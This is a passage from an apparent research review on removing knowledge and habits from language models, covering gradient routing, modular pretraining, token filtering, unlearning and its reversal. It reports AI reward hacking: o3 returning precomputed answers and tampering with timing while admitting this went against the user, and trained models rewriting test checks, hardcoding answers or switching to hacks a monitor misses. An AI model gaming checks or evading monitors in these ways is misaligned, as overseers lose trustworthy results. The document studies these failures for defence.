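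Shilov's group measured absorption by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these token counts leakage, and here it was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

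They also looked at the updates with all the masks off. Spanish text changed the reserved units much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, which is harder to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

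The more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each block, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The labels applied to whole articles, so an article labelled as medicine could still teach the model some biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

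The researchers expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM and 95–96% for the filters. The last column below shows how much biology text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Method | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology text needed to relearn |
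|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 92M tokens |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85M tokens |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92M tokens |
| RMU | – | – | 13M tokens |

The filters have negative penalties because the researchers used the saved computation for other subjects. Shilov and colleagues also report a 6% penalty to general knowledge for SGTM.

SGTM was about seven times as hard to reverse as RMU, and roughly as hard to reverse as filtering. Part of its resistance might have come from its slightly worse general ability, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general loss. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

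The main version of SGTM never learned much biology. Even with the reserved units on, its penalty on biology was 85%. This version is therefore a good substitute for filtering when labels are unreliable, but weak evidence that a model can keep a subject in a removable part. A version with looser masks stored more biology in its reserved units, with a penalty of 30% before they were deleted and 88% after.

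### GRAM: a module for each subject

A model that serves both vetted laboratories and the public needs strong knowledge when a part is on and little when it is off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, for this purpose. They developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. GRAM adds several small MLPs to each of a transformer's MLP layers, one for every subject a developer might want to switch off. The output of a layer is

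h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the large core MLP, and the other E's are the small modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. The formula resembles that of a mixture-of-experts layer, but GRAM has no router that selects modules for each token. The label on the text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on afterwards.

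- **Core batches** contain general text. The core MLP and the shared parts of the transformer, such as attention, make the prediction and learn from it. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module joins in and learns too.
- **Auxiliary batches** contain text on one special subject. The core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the core and the shared parts learn only with probability p_as.

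Tests on a small model showed a trade-off in setting each probability. If p_as is 0, the core never learns directly from specialist text. This gives the strongest separation, but the model does worse on general text and on the subjects it keeps. Setting p_as to 1 improves both, but much more of the specialist knowledge survives the deletion of its module. If p_cr is 0, the modules are never trained on general text, and switching one on makes general predictions worse. If p_cr is 1, the core comes to depend on having a module on and does worse when all are off. The researchers chose values between 0.2 and 0.5.

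Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from specialist text. In the main experiment, training froze them only about half the time (p_as = 0.5).

### Compute ratio

GRAM's results need a measure that works across subjects, because a rise of 0.1 in the loss can represent a small loss of knowledge in one subject and a large one in another. Roland's group compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size, called the baseline, that trained on all the data. The compute ratio of a model M on dataset D is

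CR(M, D) = (baseline steps needed to reach M's loss on D) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss on D)

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 7,000. The model without the module has a compute ratio of 0.7 on virology. The researchers find the matching step by fitting the curve L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^−α to the baseline's loss at step s. They can extend this curve past step 10,000, so a model that beats the fully trained baseline gets a ratio above 1.

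Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowledge of English, which no method is meant to remove, so a ratio of 0.7 doesn't mean that the model kept 70% of its virology knowledge. The useful comparison is with a model that was never trained on virology.

The first test used a model with 26 million weights and stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, got their own modules, and the other 44 were general text. The researchers compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tested LoRA adapters and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the text to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. The last column shows the ratio after an attempt to restore the removed topics with further training.

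| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was very close to filtering in every column and took one training run instead of five. Retraining almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. Given a story opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots with it off.

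With 20 removable topics instead of 4, the model did about as well on general stories and on the topics it kept. Removal was slightly less complete, probably because each topic had less text.

### Four specialist subjects in one model

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49 million weights. The core text included general scientific papers so that a module would not simply learn what papers look like.

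With a module off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a filtered model, while its performance on general text stayed near the baseline. Scaling the module's output up gradually from zero to full strength steadily improved the model on that subject and left general text unaffected. This is good evidence that each module affects little besides its own subject. Switching a module off also increased the loss mainly on specialist words such as "fission".

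The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning each model on half a million tokens about each subject. Models made with filtering, GRAM or LoRA recovered little of it, but those made with MaxEnt recovered most of it. The fine-tuning used only about 1.3% of the original text on each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data, an attacker could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

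A capability profile is the set of capabilities switched on in one configuration of a model. Four modules, each on or off, give 2⁴ = 16 profiles, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. The experiments tested six of them: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. The model performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on at once.

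### LoRA adapters as removable parts

LoRA adapters are the closest competitor to GRAM. To use them, a developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each special subject. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that never saw any text labelled with that subject. In the 800M model, the adapters matched GRAM on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects.

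The two methods differed when several parts were on together. Adding all four adapters to the model made it worse on every subject, probably because each adapter had trained without the others, though the researchers say they have no clear explanation. The shape of the modules doesn't seem to matter, since GRAM worked about equally well with LoRA adapters as its modules, and so did the competing method with small MLPs as its adapters. The difference comes from whether the special subjects are part of the main training or come afterwards.

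Roland's group also warn that their experiment favoured LoRA, because each subject had little text and the models trained on it only once. Small adapters may not have room for a subject that makes up a large share of the training data.

### Training with half the labels missing

Real training data rarely comes with complete labels, so the researchers took a model with 400 million weights and hid the labels on half of its training text. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM switched on every module for that text and let the whole network learn from it. With all the modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the special subjects, while filtering and LoRA both had 0.85. A lower ratio is better on these subjects because the aim is to remove the knowledge. On general text, where a higher ratio is better, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 compared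 with 0.99.

The strongest practical argument for GRAM is that it beats the method researchers normally treat as ideal. Absorption is probably the reason, though the paper doesn't test this directly. This test also required much smaller modules and a slightly smaller core.

The labels were missing at random, which is probably easier to handle than the gaps a real classifier would leave. A classifier that searches for dangerous biology will tend to miss unusual texts, and those may be the least similar to the texts it finds. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question in a blog post about the work. The "California" experiment gives some reason for optimism, because the routed dimension also collected related words that had no labels.

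### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training text in proportion. At each size they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects and regained less after an attack. This is probably because a small model mostly learns general English, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns specialist material that it can't get from other text.

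These results are relative to a baseline that also improves with size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. This matters for safety because whether a model can help with a weapon depends on its absolute ability, not on how far it is behind another model.

At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better than the trend would predict on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. The researchers trace this to a change in how they combined slopes. Large training runs add up the slopes from several small batches before changing any weights. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the small batches in a step were of the same type, which weakened the modules, so the researchers compensated by showing the models specialist text three or four times as often. At 5 billion weights they mixed the types, which fixed the weakness, but they kept the extra repetition.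 In a check at 200 million weights without the repetition, mixing the types raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed ones. The unusual result therefore probably doesn't affect the conclusion about removal, but there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

### Filtering single tokens

Data filtering has also improved. Roland's group filtered out whole datasets, and most other filters drop whole documents, so they must either keep a medical paragraph in a travel article or drop the entire article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. A small classifier marks the target tokens, which in this paper are those about medicine. Training then either leaves these tokens in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a blank marker.

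At the same level of medical ability, models trained this way were better at biology than models trained on filtered documents, and the advantage grew with model size. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, an ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the medical performance of the blank-marker version, and about one thirtieth to match that of document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and restoring their medical ability took about 13 times as much text as it did after RMU.

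The compute ratios of 0.6 to 0.8 in the GRAM experiments are far higher than one seven-thousandth, or about 0.0001. This doesn't show that GRAM failed, because the two measurements are very different. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test text, while Roland's group averaged over all the words in a paper, including the ordinary ones. The baselines and subjects also differed. A fair comparison would train GRAM and a token filter on the same data.

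Token filtering is still sensitive to bad labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that looks even slightly suspicious, but the model then loses some general ability. Each training run also still produces a model with only one set of capabilities, so better filtering doesn't help a company that wants to offer different capabilities to different kinds of user.

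### A separate part for each of six million articles

A module for each subject becomes impractical if the aim is to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright complaint. For this case, at about the same time as GRAM, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) built the model in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a transformer with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of the roughly six million articles as a separate source.

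Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks. Only the shared neurons and those 100 sinks are on while the model learns from the article. To make the model forget the article, a developer stops using those sinks.

This method relies on interference between articles. Unlike in GRAM, the shared neurons are never stopped from learning, so every article updates them, and many of these updates disturb what they have learned about any one article. A given sink is on for only about one article in 80, so it learns the particular facts in those articles faster than the shared neurons do. Once the sinks predict a fact well, little error remains to keep it in the shared neurons, and other updates gradually erase it there. When a fact appears in many articles, they keep reinforcing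 it, so the shared neurons retain it.

The researchers tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions, counting a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average wrong answer. When they turned off an article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar article, the model mostly lost the facts found only in the first article and kept the facts it shared with other articles. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the first article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

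In a second experiment, the seven Harry Potter books had their own set of sinks. With these sinks turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them. Ordinary unlearning was reversed within ten training steps. The model also matched a standard transformer on four general tests, so the separation seems to do little harm to general performance.

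These tests switched sinks off rather than deleting them, so anyone with the weights could switch them back on. Sinks can be deleted permanently, but articles share them. Deleting one article's 100 sinks from the pool of 8,000 neurons also removes an average of 1.25% of every other article's sinks, and deleting 100 articles this way would remove about 72% of the pool. The method is therefore better suited to a company that runs the model itself and receives many removal requests than to one that wants to publish a model with many articles deleted. Ghosal and colleagues also note that the developer has to define the sources before training, and that requests that cut across those sources remain an unsolved problem.

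### Obstacles to using these methods in practice

The most basic obstacle is that wanted and unwanted abilities can depend on the same knowledge. Vaccine research and weapons research share a great deal of biology, and no training method can both keep and remove it. Cloud's group argue that routing could at least isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, since a filter strict enough to prevent weapons work might have to remove most of biology. But they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment gives some idea of the harm, even when the subject removed is as easy to name as biology.

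It is also unclear whether the separation survives post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Roland's group say post-training could strengthen or erode the separation, and Ghosal's group leave the question open for their models. Token filtering provides some relevant evidence. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, and those with blanked-out medical tokens refused such questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Deleting knowledge therefore need not make a model harder to control, but those models had no modules whose separation post-training could disturb.

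The evidence for SGTM and GRAM also comes mostly from measuring loss on text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Roland's group acknowledge that developers may not want the added complexity. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it is not sure it ever will.

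## Removing a learned habit by deleting the part that holds it

Deleting a virology module makes a model worse at virology. But sometimes a developer wants to keep an ability and remove only the model's tendency to misuse it. For example, a coding assistant must be able to edit test files, but it shouldn't rewrite the tests so that faulty code passes. That would be reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended.

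### Being able to cheat and tending to cheat

Recent models sometimes reward hack even when they can tell that the user wouldn't want it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. When the evaluators asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

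Abilities and tendencies also need different measurements. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance of success on a task in two ways:

ability: P = σ(a(θ − b))

tendency: P = A·σ(a(θ − b_low))·σ(a(b_high − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), θ is the model's level of the ability or tendency, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes with θ. For an ability, a higher level always helps, and b is the level that gives an even chance of success. For a tendency, both too little and too much can cause failure, so success requires a level between b_low and b_high. The constant A makes the highest chance equal to 1. For example, if a model has to pick the fuller of two pots, and the red one holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red will make it choose wrongly even if it can compare the two numbers perfectly.

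A low rate of hacking doesn't by itself show that a developer has removed the tendency to hack, because a model that can no longer write code won't hack either. The developer also has to check that the model still solves tasks honestly.

### How a few examples become a habit

Reward hacking usually develops in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple setting for studying it. The model gets some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It also gets the code that checks the answer, and it returns both the answer and the code. The reward depends only on whether the returned answer passes the returned check, so the model can get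 the reward by changing the check to accept anything.

Khalifa's group first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, but after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of attempts in the final test. The same model did not learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without those examples. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even with them.

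One remedy is to lower the reward whenever a monitor finds cheating, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses.

### The diamond and the ghost

Cloud and colleagues had already tried another approach in 2024. They used gradient routing to train a tiny network to move around a five-by-five grid. Each grid had a diamond the network was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. The training signal differed between the two only if the square the network reached was under oversight, and the network's input showed which squares were.

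In ordinary training, the network lost a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained a point for reaching either square in any other case. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

For the routed version, the researchers gave the network two modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the network reached a diamond under oversight, only the diamond module learned from the attempt. When it reached the ghost under oversight, only the ghost module did. All other attempts updated the whole network. In a talk on Cloud and colleagues' work, one of the group summed up the idea as "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

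After training, the researchers used the diamond module alone. It beat the ordinary methods even with 1% of squares under oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as those methods did with six times as much oversight. But the network had only about 273,000 weights, and the two habits were separate from the start, since going to one square meant not going to the other.

### GRAFT

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method is called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning).

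1. Freeze a trained model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every MLP layer, a retain set and a forget set. In the 8-billion-weight model they tested, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the model's size.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets on, and calculate the reward as usual.
3. Run the monitor on every attempt. If it flags an attempt as hacking, update only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise, update both sets.
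4. In the same training step, switch off the forget set, let the model attempt some separate "anchor" tasks, and update the retain set.
5. When training ends, delete the forget set.

The main training always has both sets on, so only the anchor tasks directly train the model in the form it will have after the deletion. Ideally, the anchor tasks resemble the main ones but offer no way to cheat.

The flag determines which neurons learn from an attempt and doesn't affect the attempt's reward. A hack that escapes the monitor therefore gets no more reward than one that is caught, so the model has no incentive to hide what it is doing. The updates from flagged attempts are doubled in strength for the same reason. They reach only half of the new neurons, so at normal strength training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, which would in effect penalize being flagged.

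Reinforcement learning of this kind compares each attempt with others on the same prompt. In GRAFT, the strength of an update depends on

â = (r − average reward of the unflagged attempts) / (spread of all the rewards + ε)

where r is the attempt's own reward and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags the first. The average of the other three is 1/3, so before the division the honest success gets +2/3 and each failure gets −1/3, which adds up to zero. If the average included the flagged attempt, these three would get +1/2, −1/2 and −1/2. The retain set would then learn mostly from discouragement, which Ward's group found made the final model less stable.

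### Cheating at arithmetic in Qwen3-8B

Ward's group tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B, which they had first fine-tuned on the same slightly contaminated solutions. After this fine-tuning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. The monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the check with one that always passes, but missed all other hacks, such as deleting only the rule that each number must be used once. The anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems.

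Before the deletion, the model used the flagged hack in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it used hacks of any kind in only 1.6%. On a version of the task without the two files, where cheating is impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning.

A reward penalty eliminated the hack that the monitor flagged, but the model learned to delete the rule about using each number once, and did so in about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags might have concluded that this model never cheated.

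The version without routing, in which every attempt updated both sets of neurons, is the most informative comparison for localisation. Deleting one set still left hacking in about 22% of attempts, so removing new neurons is not enough by itself. In the version with routing, training had gathered the habit into the neurons that were later deleted, so nobody had to search for it. The experiment gives no reason to think that a habit learned in ordinary training would be stored in one place.

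The forget set also carried the habit to two other coding tests, in which the model could again edit the checks.

| Share of attempts that cheat | Before reinforcement learning | Both sets on | Forget set deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 4.7% | up to 38% | 1.6% |
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its code, which was not possible in Countdown-Code, so the forget set had learned something more general than one edit to one file. However, in four of five versions of these tests that looked less like the training tasks, the habit hardly appeared, and deleting the forget set lowered the model's honest performance by 3 to 7 points. The forget set also held useful skills, probably because unflagged attempts updated both sets.

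### Supplying the habit during training

Two of the methods that Ward's group compared with GRAFT use a prompt or a change to the activations to induce the bad behaviour during training, to reduce the pressure on the model to learn it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on code that cheated to pass the visible test, and added a request for such code to each training prompt. When prompted without the request, the trained model cheated less than one trained on the same code with ordinary prompts. The other method, preventative steering, adds a direction to the model's activations that pushes it towards the bad behaviour, and removes that direction after training.

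On Countdown-Code, both methods reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems honestly with either method than with GRAFT. But when Ward's group changed the task so that only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

Inoculation prompting can also leave a habit that certain cues still trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The method also needs a prompt that makes the model show the behaviour. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested three cases where no prompt could do this, including one in which the unwanted ability was writing in a new cipher. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest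 methods. Preventative steering worked in two of the cases, and the researchers' own method worked in all three. Their method trains a small adapter on the bad behaviour alone, attaches it while the model learns the real task, and then discards it.

GRAFT's forget set resembles such an adapter, except that it learns the behaviour during the main training.

### Six small environments

Ward's group also trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights, on six simple tasks. In one of them, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" It gets 1 point for the right answer. On questions about colour, it gets another 0.1 for each different filler word it uses from a list of four. The monitor detects "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed". With no intervention, the model used both "actually" and "indeed". With a penalty for flagged words, it ended up using "indeed".

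Averaged across the six tasks, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method and improved on the original model's performance at the intended task. But the flag was not entirely separate from the reward here. The researchers couldn't find good anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they reused the main tasks and penalised flagged attempts in the anchor steps, which made up a fifth of the samples. In another run, they used only prompts that did not allow cheating as anchors, and the final models still did not cheat. The penalty was therefore not essential, but the anchor tasks may have accounted for some of the improvement at the intended tasks.

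Leaving out anchoring made no clear difference in Qwen3-8B, but here it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two of the six environments.

### Learning from other models' cheating

In the largest test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B with ordinary fine-tuning on recordings of other models doing long programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, prompting it to find a way around the intended solution.

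With this prompt, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the tasks. The original model cheated on about 30%, and so did a model trained only on the honest recordings. GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues add that if a model won't cheat when told to, it is failing to follow instructions, which a developer may not want.

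The deletion alone also can't explain the cheating rate of zero. Removing both sets of new neurons would restore the original model, which cheated on 30% of the tasks, so the retain set must be suppressing cheating. It may have learned to counteract the forget set during training and kept suppressing cheating after the forget set was deleted, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Whether different hacks share machinery

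GRAFT suppressed hacks that the monitor never caught, which suggests that different ways of cheating depend on some of the same units. Ward and colleagues consider two such explanations. The forget set may already make unflagged hacks likely, leaving little for the retain set to learn from them. Or it may absorb most of each update, as the routed neurons seemed to do in earlier work on knowledge. They call their evidence for absorption weak, because the updates to the two sets did not separate clearly in exploratory tests.

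The Qwen3-8B result has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve shared units. The model had already learned a flagged hack that earned the full reward, so finding another would not have increased its reward, and unflagged hacks never became common during training. This can't explain the Qwen3-32B result, where the recordings were fixed in advance, or the results from the small environments where the model kept using unflagged hacks throughout training, so those results are better evidence for shared units.

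The sharing has limits. One of the small tasks, addition, used the same four filler words, and the monitor for it normally caught only "indeed". When the researchers reversed this, so that the monitor caught the other three words and missed "indeed", the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

### What remains after the deletion

GRAFT needs a monitor that can detect at least one form of the habit before training starts. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a LessWrong post, reports an attempt to avoid using labelled hacks by starting one adapter with a tendency to hack. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, whereas methods with labels suppressed nearly all of it. Ward's monitors were also simple rules known to miss some cases, and the reinforcement learning tasks each took a single reply. A habit such as deceiving users would be harder to define and flag.

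GRAFT can also fail when the model does nothing but cheat. In a harder version of a number-sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every prompt, so there were no honest attempts to train the retain set on. A reward penalty did slightly better there because it made honest sorting more rewarding relative to cheating.

The frozen weights still contain everything the model had learned before reinforcement learning about tests, files and ways to cheat. Deleting the forget set removes only what reinforcement learning added there, so the model may still be able to cheat if further training rewards cheating. Ward's group did not retrain the cut models on tasks that reward cheating, so it is unknown whether the habit would return faster than it first developed.

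## Working out which behaviours a cut rules out

A developer who deletes part of a model usually wants to conclude that the model will no longer do something, whoever uses it and whatever they ask. But a deletion only changes weights, so any conclusion about behaviour depends on several assumptions.

### The argument from a missing part

1. The behaviour needs a particular skill.
2. That skill has its own part of the network.
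3. The developer deletes all of that part.
4. Nothing else supplies the skill, inside the network or outside it.
5. So the model can no longer produce the behaviour, or any other behaviour that needs the skill.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The four conditions for a removable part cover most of what the argument assumes about the network. They don't establish that the behaviour needs the skill, or that a user, a document or a search engine can't supply it, and inspecting the weights couldn't establish either point.

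The argument is attractive because a developer doesn't have to foresee every way a skill could do harm. Stephen Casper, posting as scasper, argued in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) that AI systems in high-stakes settings should have only the knowledge they need for their job. One of his main reasons was that narrowing a model might prevent failures that nobody can trigger, or even imagine, before its release.

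He distinguished two ways of narrowing what a model can do. Active scoping removes a list of unwanted abilities, while passive scoping removes all abilities except those the job needs. Active scoping can prevent unforeseen uses of a listed ability, but only passive scoping removes abilities that nobody thought to list.

The premise that each skill has its own part would be more plausible if a small, structured change in the training data changed only a few of the final weights. One test would be to train an image classifier twice, the second time with a third eye added to every photo of a dog. If the premise is right, the two networks should differ mainly in the weights that store how many eyes a dog has. The Spanish experiment with SGTM gives some reason for doubt, since training on each of the two languages changed the unreserved weights by similar amounts.

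### Counting combinations of six skills

Suppose a model has six skills: chemistry, arithmetic, coding, translation, persuasive writing and finding information about people. Suppose also that each combination of skills makes one behaviour possible, and that the behaviour fails if any of those skills is missing. Each skill is either in a combination or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 63 without the empty one. If a developer deletes d of n skills, 2^(n−d) − 1 non-empty combinations are left.

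In the first three rows below, the developer wants to prevent every behaviour that uses chemistry. In the last two, the developer wants to prevent targeted scams, which need both persuasive writing and information about people.

| What the cut does | Combinations left | Unwanted ones removed | Wanted ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes only chemistry | 31 | 32 of 32 | 0 |
| Removes chemistry and ruins arithmetic | 15 | 32 of 32 | 16 |
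| Removes chemistry but misses a backup copy | 63 | 0 of 32 | 0 |
| Removes persuasive writing | 31 | 16 of 16 | 16 |
| Removes only the step that combines persuasion with information about people | 47 | 16 of 16 | 0 |

If a cut also removes one entangled skill, the developer loses 16 of the 31 combinations worth keeping. If the model has a complete backup copy of what was cut, the cut has no benefit. Self-repair is a milder problem, because it restores only part of what a cut removes. Scams are the hardest case because both of the skills they need are useful elsewhere, so deleting either one does damage. The ideal cut would remove only the step that combines them. Passive scoping is much more drastic, since a model that keeps only arithmetic and coding has three combinations left.

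Real cuts tend to weaken a skill without deleting it, and this weakening matters more for longer tasks. Suppose a cut lowers the chance of getting one step right from 95% to 50%. A behaviour with a single step still works half the time. For a behaviour with ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% to about 0.1% if the errors are independent. An imperfect cut can stop a long procedure while leaving short answers available. But someone who can recognise a correct result and try the ten-step procedure a thousand times would still have about a 62% chance of getting at least one.

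The count also depends on each behaviour having only one recipe. A model can work out 6 × 7 by recalling the times table, by adding 6 seven times, or by writing and running a short program. Deleting the times table leaves the other two recipes usable. To prevent the model from working out the answer, the developer has to know every recipe and remove at least one skill from each.

### Rebuilding a concept from what remains

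*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of harmless parts combining into something unwanted. A model has six basic concepts: ears, eyes, tails, bigness, stripes and galloping. In this model, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Suppose the developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers.

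The developer can't remove the concept of a tiger by deleting a basic concept without ruining the concept of a cat or a zebra. Deleting ears, eyes or tails would ruin the cat, deleting bigness or stripes would ruin the zebra, and deleting galloping would not affect the tiger. The developer could delete the concept of a tiger itself and keep the basic ones, which corresponds to cutting the step that combines two skills. But a user can restore it in one sentence by asking the model about a big striped cat.

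Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and write it as

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

Unlearning is meant to leave a model unable to answer certain questions, but with the right prompt it can answer them about as well as the original model. In a more worrying example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data but leaves in the chemistry. A user then describes a substance with explosive properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe.

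This problem would remain even if unlearning were perfect. At best, unlearning could produce a model like one never trained on the word "bomb", which would still contain the relevant chemistry. However, the paper contains no experiments, and its argument is strongest for concepts with short definitions. One sentence is enough to restore the concept of a tiger, whereas restoring advanced virology would take far more text.

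*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises the same concern about chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, since a model might reconstruct removed knowledge of either from harmless knowledge it has kept. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control over capabilities as a separate goal from alignment. It lists compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar skills in new ways, among the open problems. Developers generally want models to have this ability.

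A user can also ask the model for several pieces of information that each look harmless and combine them outside the model, which researchers call a mosaic attack. Even completely removing the model's ability to combine the pieces would not prevent this, because the user combines them.

Some harmful abilities are also hard to separate from the ability to defend against them. A commenter on scasper's post pointed out that a model should still understand manipulation well enough to notice when a person is manipulating it. Deleting that understanding might make the model worse at deceiving people but also easier to deceive.

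### Giving the missing knowledge back in the prompt

A year after *UnUnlearning*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) whether models could use knowledge left out of their training. They filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage.

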